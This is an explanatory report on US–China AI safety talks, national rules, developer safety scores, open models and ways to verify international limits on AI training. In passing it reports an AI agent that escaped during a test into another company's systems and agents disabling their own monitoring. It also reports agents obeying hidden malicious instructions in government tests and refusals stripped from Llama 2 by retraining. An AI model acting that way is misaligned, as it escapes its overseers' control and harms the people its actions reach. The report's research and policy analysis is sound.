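The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University run talks on AI and national security, with 14 rounds held between October 2019 and June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The best-known product of the talks is a joint glossary of AI terms. In September 2026 they also led to Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of papers by one American and one Chinese author. Melanie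 Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

The Safe AI Forum and Fudan University held a workshop on 10 March 2026, where researchers compared how the United States and China regulate frontier AI and discussed international coordination. Comparing published rules carries little risk, and it can later help negotiators learn which Chinese agency could order a company to run a test.

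Serving officials also attend track 1.5 talks. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing on 25 August. The talks covered trade and political trust as well as AI.

#### Whether governments listen

The best-supported case of influence is the 2024 statement that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in track two talks on military AI, told NPR that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject. He may overrate talks he took part in, but Sarah Beran gives a similar account of how track two talks helped restart military contacts.

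Individuals have also influenced AI safety work in China. The Carnegie Endowment traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, to a small group of scientists who became worried about AI in the late 2010s. Prominent members of China's AI community later took part in international meetings, including the Bletchley summit, and helped create the association. These meetings may have strengthened their case at home, but people with good government connections are also more likely to be invited.

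The evidence from September 2026 is weaker. Trump and Xi approved an incident channel about two weeks after the Brookings papers appeared, but other experts had proposed similar channels earlier, and the presidents didn't adopt Jiang's military version. Shortly before the summit, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported that the group's work helps inform official talks but that neither government had publicly endorsed its proposals.

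Good work can also go unused. Yaqi Li's essay in China Focus points out that there is no mechanism for passing the definitions in the joint glossary to NIST, the American standards agency. Li thinks the Americans who attend these talks and the people who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly belong to separate groups. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, which helps them pass on ideas but makes Western colleagues wonder whether their opinions are independent.

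Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss evaluations, incident reporting and responsible release. The group would also provide a forum for unofficial ideas. She warns that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to talk without fearing problems with future travel. If Ding is right about tacit knowledge, losing these contacts now would make complex safety methods harder to share later, even if the governments wanted to.

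### Whether the talks mainly gather intelligence

Some defenders of the talks openly value them as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue gives Americans "visibility into where China is going". She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", as Chow reports. Li also urges Washington to treat research cooperation as "intelligence, not concession". These arguments may win over sceptics in Congress, but they give Chinese participants a good reason to say less.

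Both sides learn things they could use against each other. Even questions can reveal a lot. If American engineers keep asking how to stop an agent from disabling its own monitoring, their Chinese counterparts may guess that an American laboratory has that problem. A spy service could also use a conference to find out who knows what and who might be worth recruiting.

A country isn't always harmed when its rival learns more about it, as the American overestimate of Soviet missiles in the 1950s showed. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, an American think tank, told NPR that unofficial talks show each side how the other makes decisions and how it might react. If the Chinese government understood why an American laboratory had delayed a model, it would be less likely to mistake the delay for a sign of a secret military project.

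The United States has more to lose from exchanges about building models, because its laboratories are ahead, but it may learn more from exchanges about policy, because the Chinese government makes decisions in private. Some useful technology also comes from China. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain an OpenAI agent that had reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

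A workable rule would be for each side to bring to meetings only material its government would be willing to see published. A rival would then gain little by passing the material to its spies, and participants could spend their time explaining it instead of guarding it. The rule is harder to follow in conversation than in writing, particularly for the people who know the most. Governments could send experts who have never worked with secret models, but the people who best understand how to test frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them.

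## Safeguards each country adopts on its own

Exchanges between experts reduce risk only if someone then tests a model or delays a release. Sheehan, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in July 2026 that Washington and Beijing will make the most important decisions about AI safety at home, and that each will act because it thinks its own security requires it to, whatever the other does. He treats a binding agreement between them as a bonus.

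In this view, talks can improve each side's safeguards. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with an adversary. Talks can also show each side how seriously the other is working on a risk. American officials can't simply take a Chinese colleague's word that Beijing is testing for a danger, but a detailed conversation often reveals whether anyone there has thought hard about it. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is taking no precautions.

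### When self-interest is enough

A government has a selfish reason to adopt a safeguard if it costs less than the harm it prevents in that government's own country. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and reduces the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, which prevents an expected $1 billion of damage. If 40% of the damage would fall at home, the country avoids an expected $400 million in damage, so the safeguard is worth paying for. If only 10% would, the country avoids $100 million and is better off not paying, although the world as a whole would gain $800 million after the cost.

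Sheehan's phrase "regardless of what the other does" fits some dangers better than others. If a developer makes its own agents less likely to escape control, the benefit doesn't depend on the other country's policy. The benefit of safeguards against misuse does, because criminals can switch models. If four out of five attackers would move to a foreign model, the safeguard in the example prevents only a fifth as much harm. Even if 40% of the damage would have occurred at home, the country would spend $200 million to save $80 million.

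American policy in 2026 shows that a country may pursue AI safeguards out of self-interest. The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). But in May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, it was negotiating with the leading companies over government tests, even though China had offered nothing in return. The companies were also acting in their own interest, since they hoped to avoid harsher measures.

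### American safeguards

#### Federal tests and company promises

Federal policy concentrates on hacking and national security, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes. Its main instrument is the executive order of June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a voluntary process in three steps:

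1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that has chosen to take part gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The order states that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence. Its threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses wouldn't meet it. The model-testing centre CAISI can look at other dangers under its own voluntary agreements with developers.

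The companies made broader promises on 29 September, when five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and the chip maker Nvidia signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

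On 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They have until the end of January to form the board committees and write standards for their controls. These dates make the accord easier to judge than most voluntary promises. But the companies and the government haven't yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Auditors hired in December may therefore start work before the scope of their audits is settled.

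#### California and New York

The binding American rules on frontier models come from two states. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk. For models they use only internally, they must regularly send summaries of the risks to the state. This last duty matters for loss of control because a model could escape before its developer releases it.

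California's law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. It doesn't approve models, and developers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

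New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million. According to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, New York followed California in replacing mandatory safety duties with transparency requirements during negotiations over the bill. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than three hours, so the fine probably deters less than the bad publicity.

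#### Attempts to override the states

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk. But a president can't repeal a state law, and Bateman and Leicht (2025) argue in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* that Congress will decide what happens to such laws.

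Congress has considered two drafts that would override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would suspend those laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. The House draft would weaken American safeguards by overriding California's law, but the Senate draft could strengthen them even though it would override that law too.

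### Chinese safeguards

Since 2023, companies in China have had to test generative AI models and register them with the government before offering them to the public. They ask each model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, including age discrimination and "incitement to subvert state power", and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also screen the training data. Sheehan (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that these duties are stricter than any in the American order. But their main purpose is to control information.

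Chinese authorities deal with catastrophic risks mostly through guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 covers loss of control and AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends precautions to developers and users but sets no penalties. Knight and Singer conclude that talk about such risks is still more common in China than concrete action, and that China lacks the kind of technical infrastructure the United States has for measuring them.

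In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for frontier risks that sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone with ordinary monitoring. If a model crosses a "yellow line", an early warning sign, they should add safeguards and restrict access. If it crosses a "red line", they should suspend its development or deployment.

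The laboratory also tested 18 American and Chinese models in seven risk areas. None crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. For biology and chemistry, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. These results are from mid-2025, long before Mythos, so they are weak evidence of how well models can hack now. They show that Chinese researchers can test for the dangers that worry American developers. However, no Chinese law obliges companies to use the framework.

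China's emergency planning is also broader than its safety testing. The national emergency plan covers AI security incidents, and since November 2025 companies have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents within hours. These reporting rules mainly concern attacks and failures in a company's own network, so they might not cover a Chinese AI agent that entered an American server undetected.

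### How the rules compare

| | US federal government | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests before release** | Voluntary, with up to 30 days' government access | Developers assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries | Mandatory for public services, mainly about content |
| **Incident reports** | No general duty for AI developers | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. New York: 72 hours from 2027 | Hours for significant cybersecurity incidents |
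| **Catastrophic risk** | Mainly hacking, with biological and chemical threats in the accord | The main subject of both laws | Covered in guidance and voluntary frameworks |
| **Enforcement** | Criminal law, after the harm | Fines | Refusing registration, ordering changes or suspending a service |

The two American states concentrate on the dangers that matter for joint risk management, but their powers are weak. China has the strongest powers but uses them mostly for other dangers. The US federal government has the best access to secret information about threats but has chosen not to compel anyone to adopt safeguards.

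Each country could improve its safeguards by copying something that already works elsewhere. China could add tests of AI models' hacking and biology capabilities to its registration process without creating a new agency, and the United States could make its existing tests mandatory. Neither step would require the two countries to trust each other or exchange secrets.

### How developers score

The laws leave much to the developers, whose precautions vary widely. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, compares these precautions in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Eight outside experts then graded the companies on the US grade-point scale, where an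 A is worth 4 points and an F 0.

| Developer | Country | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.08 | C |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | D |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | D |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | D− |

The five American companies average 1.87 and the three Chinese companies 1.04. Three of the American companies account for almost all of the difference, since the other two, xAI and Meta, average 1.14. No company in either country got better than a D in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people.

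Companies score higher on the index if they publish their safety policies, which is more customary in the United States. A Chinese developer that passes a government test but publishes nothing about it gets little credit. The institute warned in an earlier edition that Chinese companies rely less on self-regulation because the state already regulates them. The experts' grades are also a year old and partly subjective.

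Testing models directly avoids the problem of unpublished policies. American government testers gave AI agents tasks that contained hidden malicious instructions. Knight and Singer report that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed those instructions 12 times as often as agents based on leading American models. This result supports the index's low grade for DeepSeek, but it concerns one 2025 model, and the testers work for a government that is competing with China.

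### Open models

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't recall them or stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 models this way for less than $200, using a single graphics chip.

The AI Safety Index assesses whether developers protect their safeguards from such retraining. Developers that publish their models' weights are bound to score badly on this. All three Chinese companies in the index published the weights of their main models, as did Meta at the time, so part of the apparent difference between the countries comes from comparing open models with closed ones.

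Publishing a model's weights has safety benefits. Outsiders can examine the model, and a hospital can use it to look for flaws in its own software without sending private data abroad. But the September 2025 Chinese framework warns that open models make it easier for misuse to spread. China's registration rules are a poor remedy because they cover services for the public in China, and someone in Brazil can download the weights without using any Chinese service.

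A developer can reduce the danger of an open model before releasing it, for example by testing a version trained to be as dangerous as possible. Before releasing its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it did at most slightly better than existing open models.

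Comparing a new model's danger with that of models already available makes sense for one release, but it can fail over a series of releases. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the danger can still grow a great deal over time. The comparison includes both American and Chinese models, so a careless release in one country makes the next release in the other look more acceptable.

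Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with texts about biological threats. The model resisted later attempts to teach it the subject, even with 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. However, it could still use dangerous information that a user gave it, for instance from a web search. Filtering is also less suitable for hacking, because the knowledge needed to break into software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it.

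### Where separate action fails

Some safeguards protect the country that adopts them without making its models safer for others. Much of the June order is about defending American computers. It calls for better tools for federal agencies, rural hospitals and community banks, and a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. Foreigners benefit when the clearinghouse fixes software they also use, but a Chinese hospital that runs local software does not. A country acting only in its own interest will do too little about dangers that fall mostly abroad, even with better information.

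Safeguards that a country adopts on its own are also fragile when they appear to threaten its lead. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June order two weeks before the final one, but he cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", Sheehan reports. The cancelled version would have given the government 90 days to test new models, while the final version allows 30. Trump kept the tests, so self-interest still produced a safeguard, but worry about China probably helped shorten the testing period.

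Finally, a country's safeguards can't reassure a rival if they are secret. The White House finished designing its testing framework by its deadline of 1 August but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It still hadn't published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Some secrecy is sensible, but without the details, Beijing can't tell whether a 30-day test is demanding or a formality.

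The secrecy weakens the tests for Americans too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the assessments be checked by research centres that have security clearance and don't depend on AI companies for money. American negotiators could then also describe these checks to China without revealing the tests.

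California's law is more useful in this respect because Chinese officials can read the safety frameworks it requires American developers to publish, although companies may black out trade secrets and security details. If Congress overrode the law without imposing a similar duty to publish, it would remove some of the best public evidence that American companies take precautions. The Chinese government publishes lists of registered AI services, but they don't show how the models did in their tests.

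Talks can help with this last problem, since officials can explain rules that outsiders can't see. They help less when a danger falls on others or when a safeguard would make a country lose its lead. In those cases, the country needs a reason to accept a loss, usually a promise that the other side will accept one too.

### Whether regulation loses the race

Sheehan argues that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States during that time. The argument answers a common claim by opponents of American AI rules that regulation would give China the lead. Because of the rules, some Chinese companies waited months for approval, and others gave up generative AI for industrial uses. Yet in early 2025 DeepSeek's models competed with American ones and helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology shares.

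Sheehan thinks this success depended far more on talent, capital and compute than on regulation, and that Chinese regulators limited the damage from their rules by keeping them narrow, issuing them quickly and revising them as they learned. China's experience shows that a heavily regulated industry can catch up, but not how much faster Chinese companies would have advanced without the rules. It is also weaker evidence for a country in the lead, because a follower can make up some of its delay by learning from the leader's methods.

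The United States has less experience with binding rules, but that experience supports the same conclusion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, and they have kept their lead over Chinese companies since the state's law took effect. That law mainly requires documents, so it is a fairly easy test of whether safeguards hold companies back. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a harder test, because the company waited about two months before offering a model of the same class to the public. In October, Anthropic was still tied for first place on Epoch AI's combined index.

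How much a safety rule reduces a developer's lead depends on which activity it delays. A developer that must test a model for 30 days before release loses a month of sales but little of its technical lead, because its researchers can keep building the next model and may use the new one to help them. The test would use up a sixth of a six-month lead only if the developer stopped work for those 30 days. A rule that stopped training or internal use would reduce the lead far more, and neither country has tried one.

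## Agreed limits on AI and how they could be checked

The United States and China could agree to limit AI, but each would want to know that the other was complying. Proposed limits range from conditions on the largest training runs to a halt that could last for decades.

Under a shared training threshold, developers in both countries would have to meet certain conditions, such as passing tests that both governments accept, to train a model with more than a set number of operations. California's law already applies to developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations, so negotiators could start from that number.

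The two countries could also ban certain military uses of AI. Their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons amounts to such a ban, but it includes no checks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a precedent for automating launch decisions, the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was built to launch missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. A ban on such automation would be difficult to check because an inspector in a command centre might see an officer at a desk without learning whether the officer or a program would make the launch decision in a war.

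A halt would go furthest. Nobody would develop more capable general models until people knew how to control them.

### One proposal for a halt, article by article

Researchers have drafted such agreements since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combined a worldwide moratorium with principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A far more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out 15 articles:

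1. Purpose and definitions (Articles I and II). Countries promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.
2. Decisions (III). The United States and China form an executive council, which others may join later. It acts only by consensus. A technical body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions.
3. Training (IV). Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval.
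4. Existing chips (V). Within 120 days, each country brings every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely.
5. New chips (VI). Inspectors follow AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Factories that they can't monitor stop making them.
6. Use of chips (VII). Inspectors, cameras and sensors check what the chips are doing. If they can't tell, the owner switches the chips off.
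7. Research (VIII and IX). Countries ban research that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Officials interview researchers and keep track of where they work.
8. Information (X). Both countries use their intelligence services and offer whistleblowers asylum. When the council calls for an inspection of a suspicious site, the host has 24 hours to open it.
9. Disputes and force (XI and XII). An accused country has five days to explain itself. If sanctions and other pressure fail, countries may sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort, and the others promise not to retaliate.
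10. Changes and withdrawal (XIII to XV). The technical body tests new models to see whether the thresholds are still low enough. A country that leaves gives 12 months' notice and surrenders or disables its large clusters.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of California's threshold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the ceiling, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models during a halt, including the chatbots they already have.

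Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation went into them, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. In the Singapore agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), scientists from both countries still list "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as something research has yet to provide.

The draft includes the ban on research because the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it to about a seventh. Without the ban, a fixed ceiling on operations would soon allow dangerous models, but enforcing the ban would require governments to police what scientists study. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 AI researchers, by the draft's estimate,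 but millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

The inspection clause has a gap because the council needs consensus, so Beijing could block an inspection in China and Washington could block one in the United States. The draft borrows the idea of inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A refusal would still be informative, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that negotiators could define refusal as a violation in itself.

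The draft concentrates on stopping new training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to do much to bring superintelligence closer. That assumption is weaker now that AI systems do a growing part of AI research. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what finished models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a different restraint called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Hatz summarises it, each country's critical AI infrastructure is open to attack, which could deter either country from seeking dominance through superintelligence.

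If Beijing learned that an American laboratory was close to building such a system, it could hack and corrupt the training run, then disrupt the power supply, and finally strike the data centre. Washington would have less reason to start building one if it expected this response, and neither side would need a treaty or inspectors for the deterrent to work.

Both proposals rely on the threat of force, but the institute's draft ties that threat to a numerical limit and would require an attacker to publish its reasons and its conditions for ending the attack. Under deterrence alone, each country decides when the other has gone too far, and a large commercial training run may look much like a bid for dominance. A country that expects sabotage also has good reason to bury or scatter its data centres, while a country under an agreement reassures its rival by declaring them.

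Sabotage is a weaker threat than nuclear retaliation. A country that loses a training run loses some months and money, so it might risk being sabotaged. Carrying out the threat could be far more dangerous than those losses suggest. The draft's examples of force include air strikes on Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep a promise not to retaliate if the other bombed its data centres.

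Vulnerability might still help bring about an agreement, because a government that can't expect to win alone has less to lose from a shared limit. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

### Checking a limit step by step

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the declared computing happened as declared, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres were used for anything else, and whether any data centres were left undeclared. A country that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least able to detect it, so excellent monitoring of known sites is of little use if the country can easily hide another one.

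Suppose the two countries agree that nobody may train with more than 10²⁶ operations without passing joint tests.

Each country would first declare its large data centres, listing their owners and the number and type of chips in each. The other would check the list against satellite images, power lines and signs of heat. Images can expose an undeclared site, but Epoch AI's wide range of estimates for Huawei's Horinger site suggests images are too imprecise for counting chips.

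Inspectors could count AI chips by comparing sales records with serial numbers at the sites. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and Chinese companies also make their own AI chips.

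Next, inspectors have to find out what the chips are running. A developer could give its training records to a computer cluster that both countries guard, where inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of the training and compare the results with the records. If 5% of the pieces are false, 50 checks have a 92% chance of including at least one false piece. Clever forgeries might still pass the comparison, and researchers are working on tests to catch them.

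Power meters can reveal work that a developer left out of its records. If a company reports 10,000 busy chips and 5,000 idle ones, but all 15,000 draw full power, the records are incomplete. Chips also exchange much more data when they train a model than when they answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would let a company serve its customers but not train a large model.

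People working on an AI project may notice violations that technical monitoring misses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. A secret project of that size would need hundreds of people to keep quiet, as well as the electricians and suppliers. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in private, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. This method will become less effective if AI systems take over more of the work.

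Baker and colleagues identify six kinds of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Evidence | What it offers | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data used | Researchers often break such features, and flawed chips may need replacing |
| Taps on data passing between chips | Signs of undeclared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
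| Power and heat sensors, with reruns | A rough account of all computing | Unsolved technical problems, but can fit existing chips |
| Whistleblowers | Reports of any violation | Almost ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Well tried, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence without the other side's help | In use already, but hard for third countries to confirm |

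The two governments could start using the last three at short notice. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have spent some years attacking and improving them. Scher and colleagues expect that chips able to report their own use reliably would take two to five years to develop, even against a government anxious not to get caught. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

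### How many chips a violator would need

The number of chips needed for a training run is the total number of operations divided by what one chip does during the run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice developers get only part of that, say 40%. At that rate, each chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in a 90-day run (7.776 million seconds), so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips. They would draw about 22 megawatts, not counting cooling.

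A violator who waits needs fewer chips. The table shows how many it would take to reach the same level of ability if training methods keep improving at their past rate.

| | 90-day run | One-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| After one year of progress | 10,700 | 2,600 |
| After two years | 3,600 | 880 |
| After three years | 1,200 | 290 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and consider clusters below 100 quite difficult to find. A secret 90-day training run using present methods is therefore unlikely to stay hidden. Two years later, a country willing to spend a year training its model would have a much better chance of hiding the project. It could also split the chips between several ordinary buildings, since developers are getting better at training one model across distant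 sites.

A long run is risky for the developer because it gives spies and whistleblowers more time to expose it. But technical progress is a worse problem for a fixed threshold. The table shows that after two years of progress, the run takes only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below the limit, so the developer wouldn't have to hide it.

Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. They could also restrict research, as the institute's draft does, or accept that the limit is temporary. Baker and colleagues favour using verification to oversee the most advanced models, so that people can prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap to develop.

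### Why missile limits were easier to check than germ weapons

American and Soviet negotiators limited missile launchers, such as silos and submarines, because they are large and slow to build, and satellites could count them. In 1972 the two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. After the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles, inspectors watched the gates of designated former production sites for 13 years. They couldn't go inside, but they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles big enough to carry a missile. The START treaty of 1991 added the exchange of data from test flights and, in its first few years, hundreds of inspections.

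Negotiators also left out what they couldn't check. The test ban of 1963 allowed underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected in 1989 and described it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

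An AI data centre resembles a Soviet vaccine factory more than a missile silo, because the same equipment can do permitted and forbidden work. But a data centre needs far more power and specialised equipment than a germ laboratory, which makes it easier to find. Pasechnik's story is a reason to pay attention to insiders, but he came forward 17 years after his country signed the treaty, which is probably too long to wait under an AI agreement.

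Inspections don't guarantee success either. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of developing a forbidden missile. Russia had tested it after the inspections ended.

### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Proposals to control chips often treat them like uranium, as a scarce input that is difficult to make. But chips emit no radiation for a detector to pick up. A finished model also has no good nuclear equivalent, because someone who steals its weights can make as many copies as the available chips will run. A limit on training can't undo a theft or an open release.

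Hatz writes that critics of the comparison also object that private companies develop most AI and that governments don't agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. She argues that the history can still be useful as a warning about what not to try.

One such warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could say the same of any AI limit that froze the present gap. Under the institute's draft, American companies would keep the best existing models and most of the chips but give up the chance to move further ahead. Each side could therefore think the other had the better deal.

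Agreements also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. A rule that only requires tests can survive an occasional violation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the most successful nuclear treaty, has survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could be fatal, so their agreement would have to work better than that treaty.

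### Objections to verified limits

Several imperfect methods can together be likely to expose a violation of an AI agreement, although many people doubt that a determined state could be caught. For example, three independent methods that each have a 50% chance of exposing a secret project would together have an 87.5% chance. The chance is lower if one tactic can defeat all three, such as hiding the whole project inside a military base.

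Verification could also expose secrets. An inspector might learn how a laboratory trains its models, and a sensor might contain a spying device. Possible precautions include publishing the sensors' designs, letting both sides take random samples apart, and running tests on guarded computers that release only a pass or fail result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of confidential testing with Anthropic. The draft would allow foreign inspectors less access to sensitive military data centres, which would make the agreement easier to sign but create an obvious place to hide violations.

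The same chips run chatbots, weather forecasts and medical research. Limiting the rules to large clusters would spare most users, and the draft exempts work such as medicine and self-driving cars. But the rules would still stop companies from improving their most profitable general models, whatever inspection method is used.

The objection in Washington is more basic. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown and written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. An agreement run by two governments would avoid the UN, which he distrusts, but would bring Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as yearly confidential reports on data centres.

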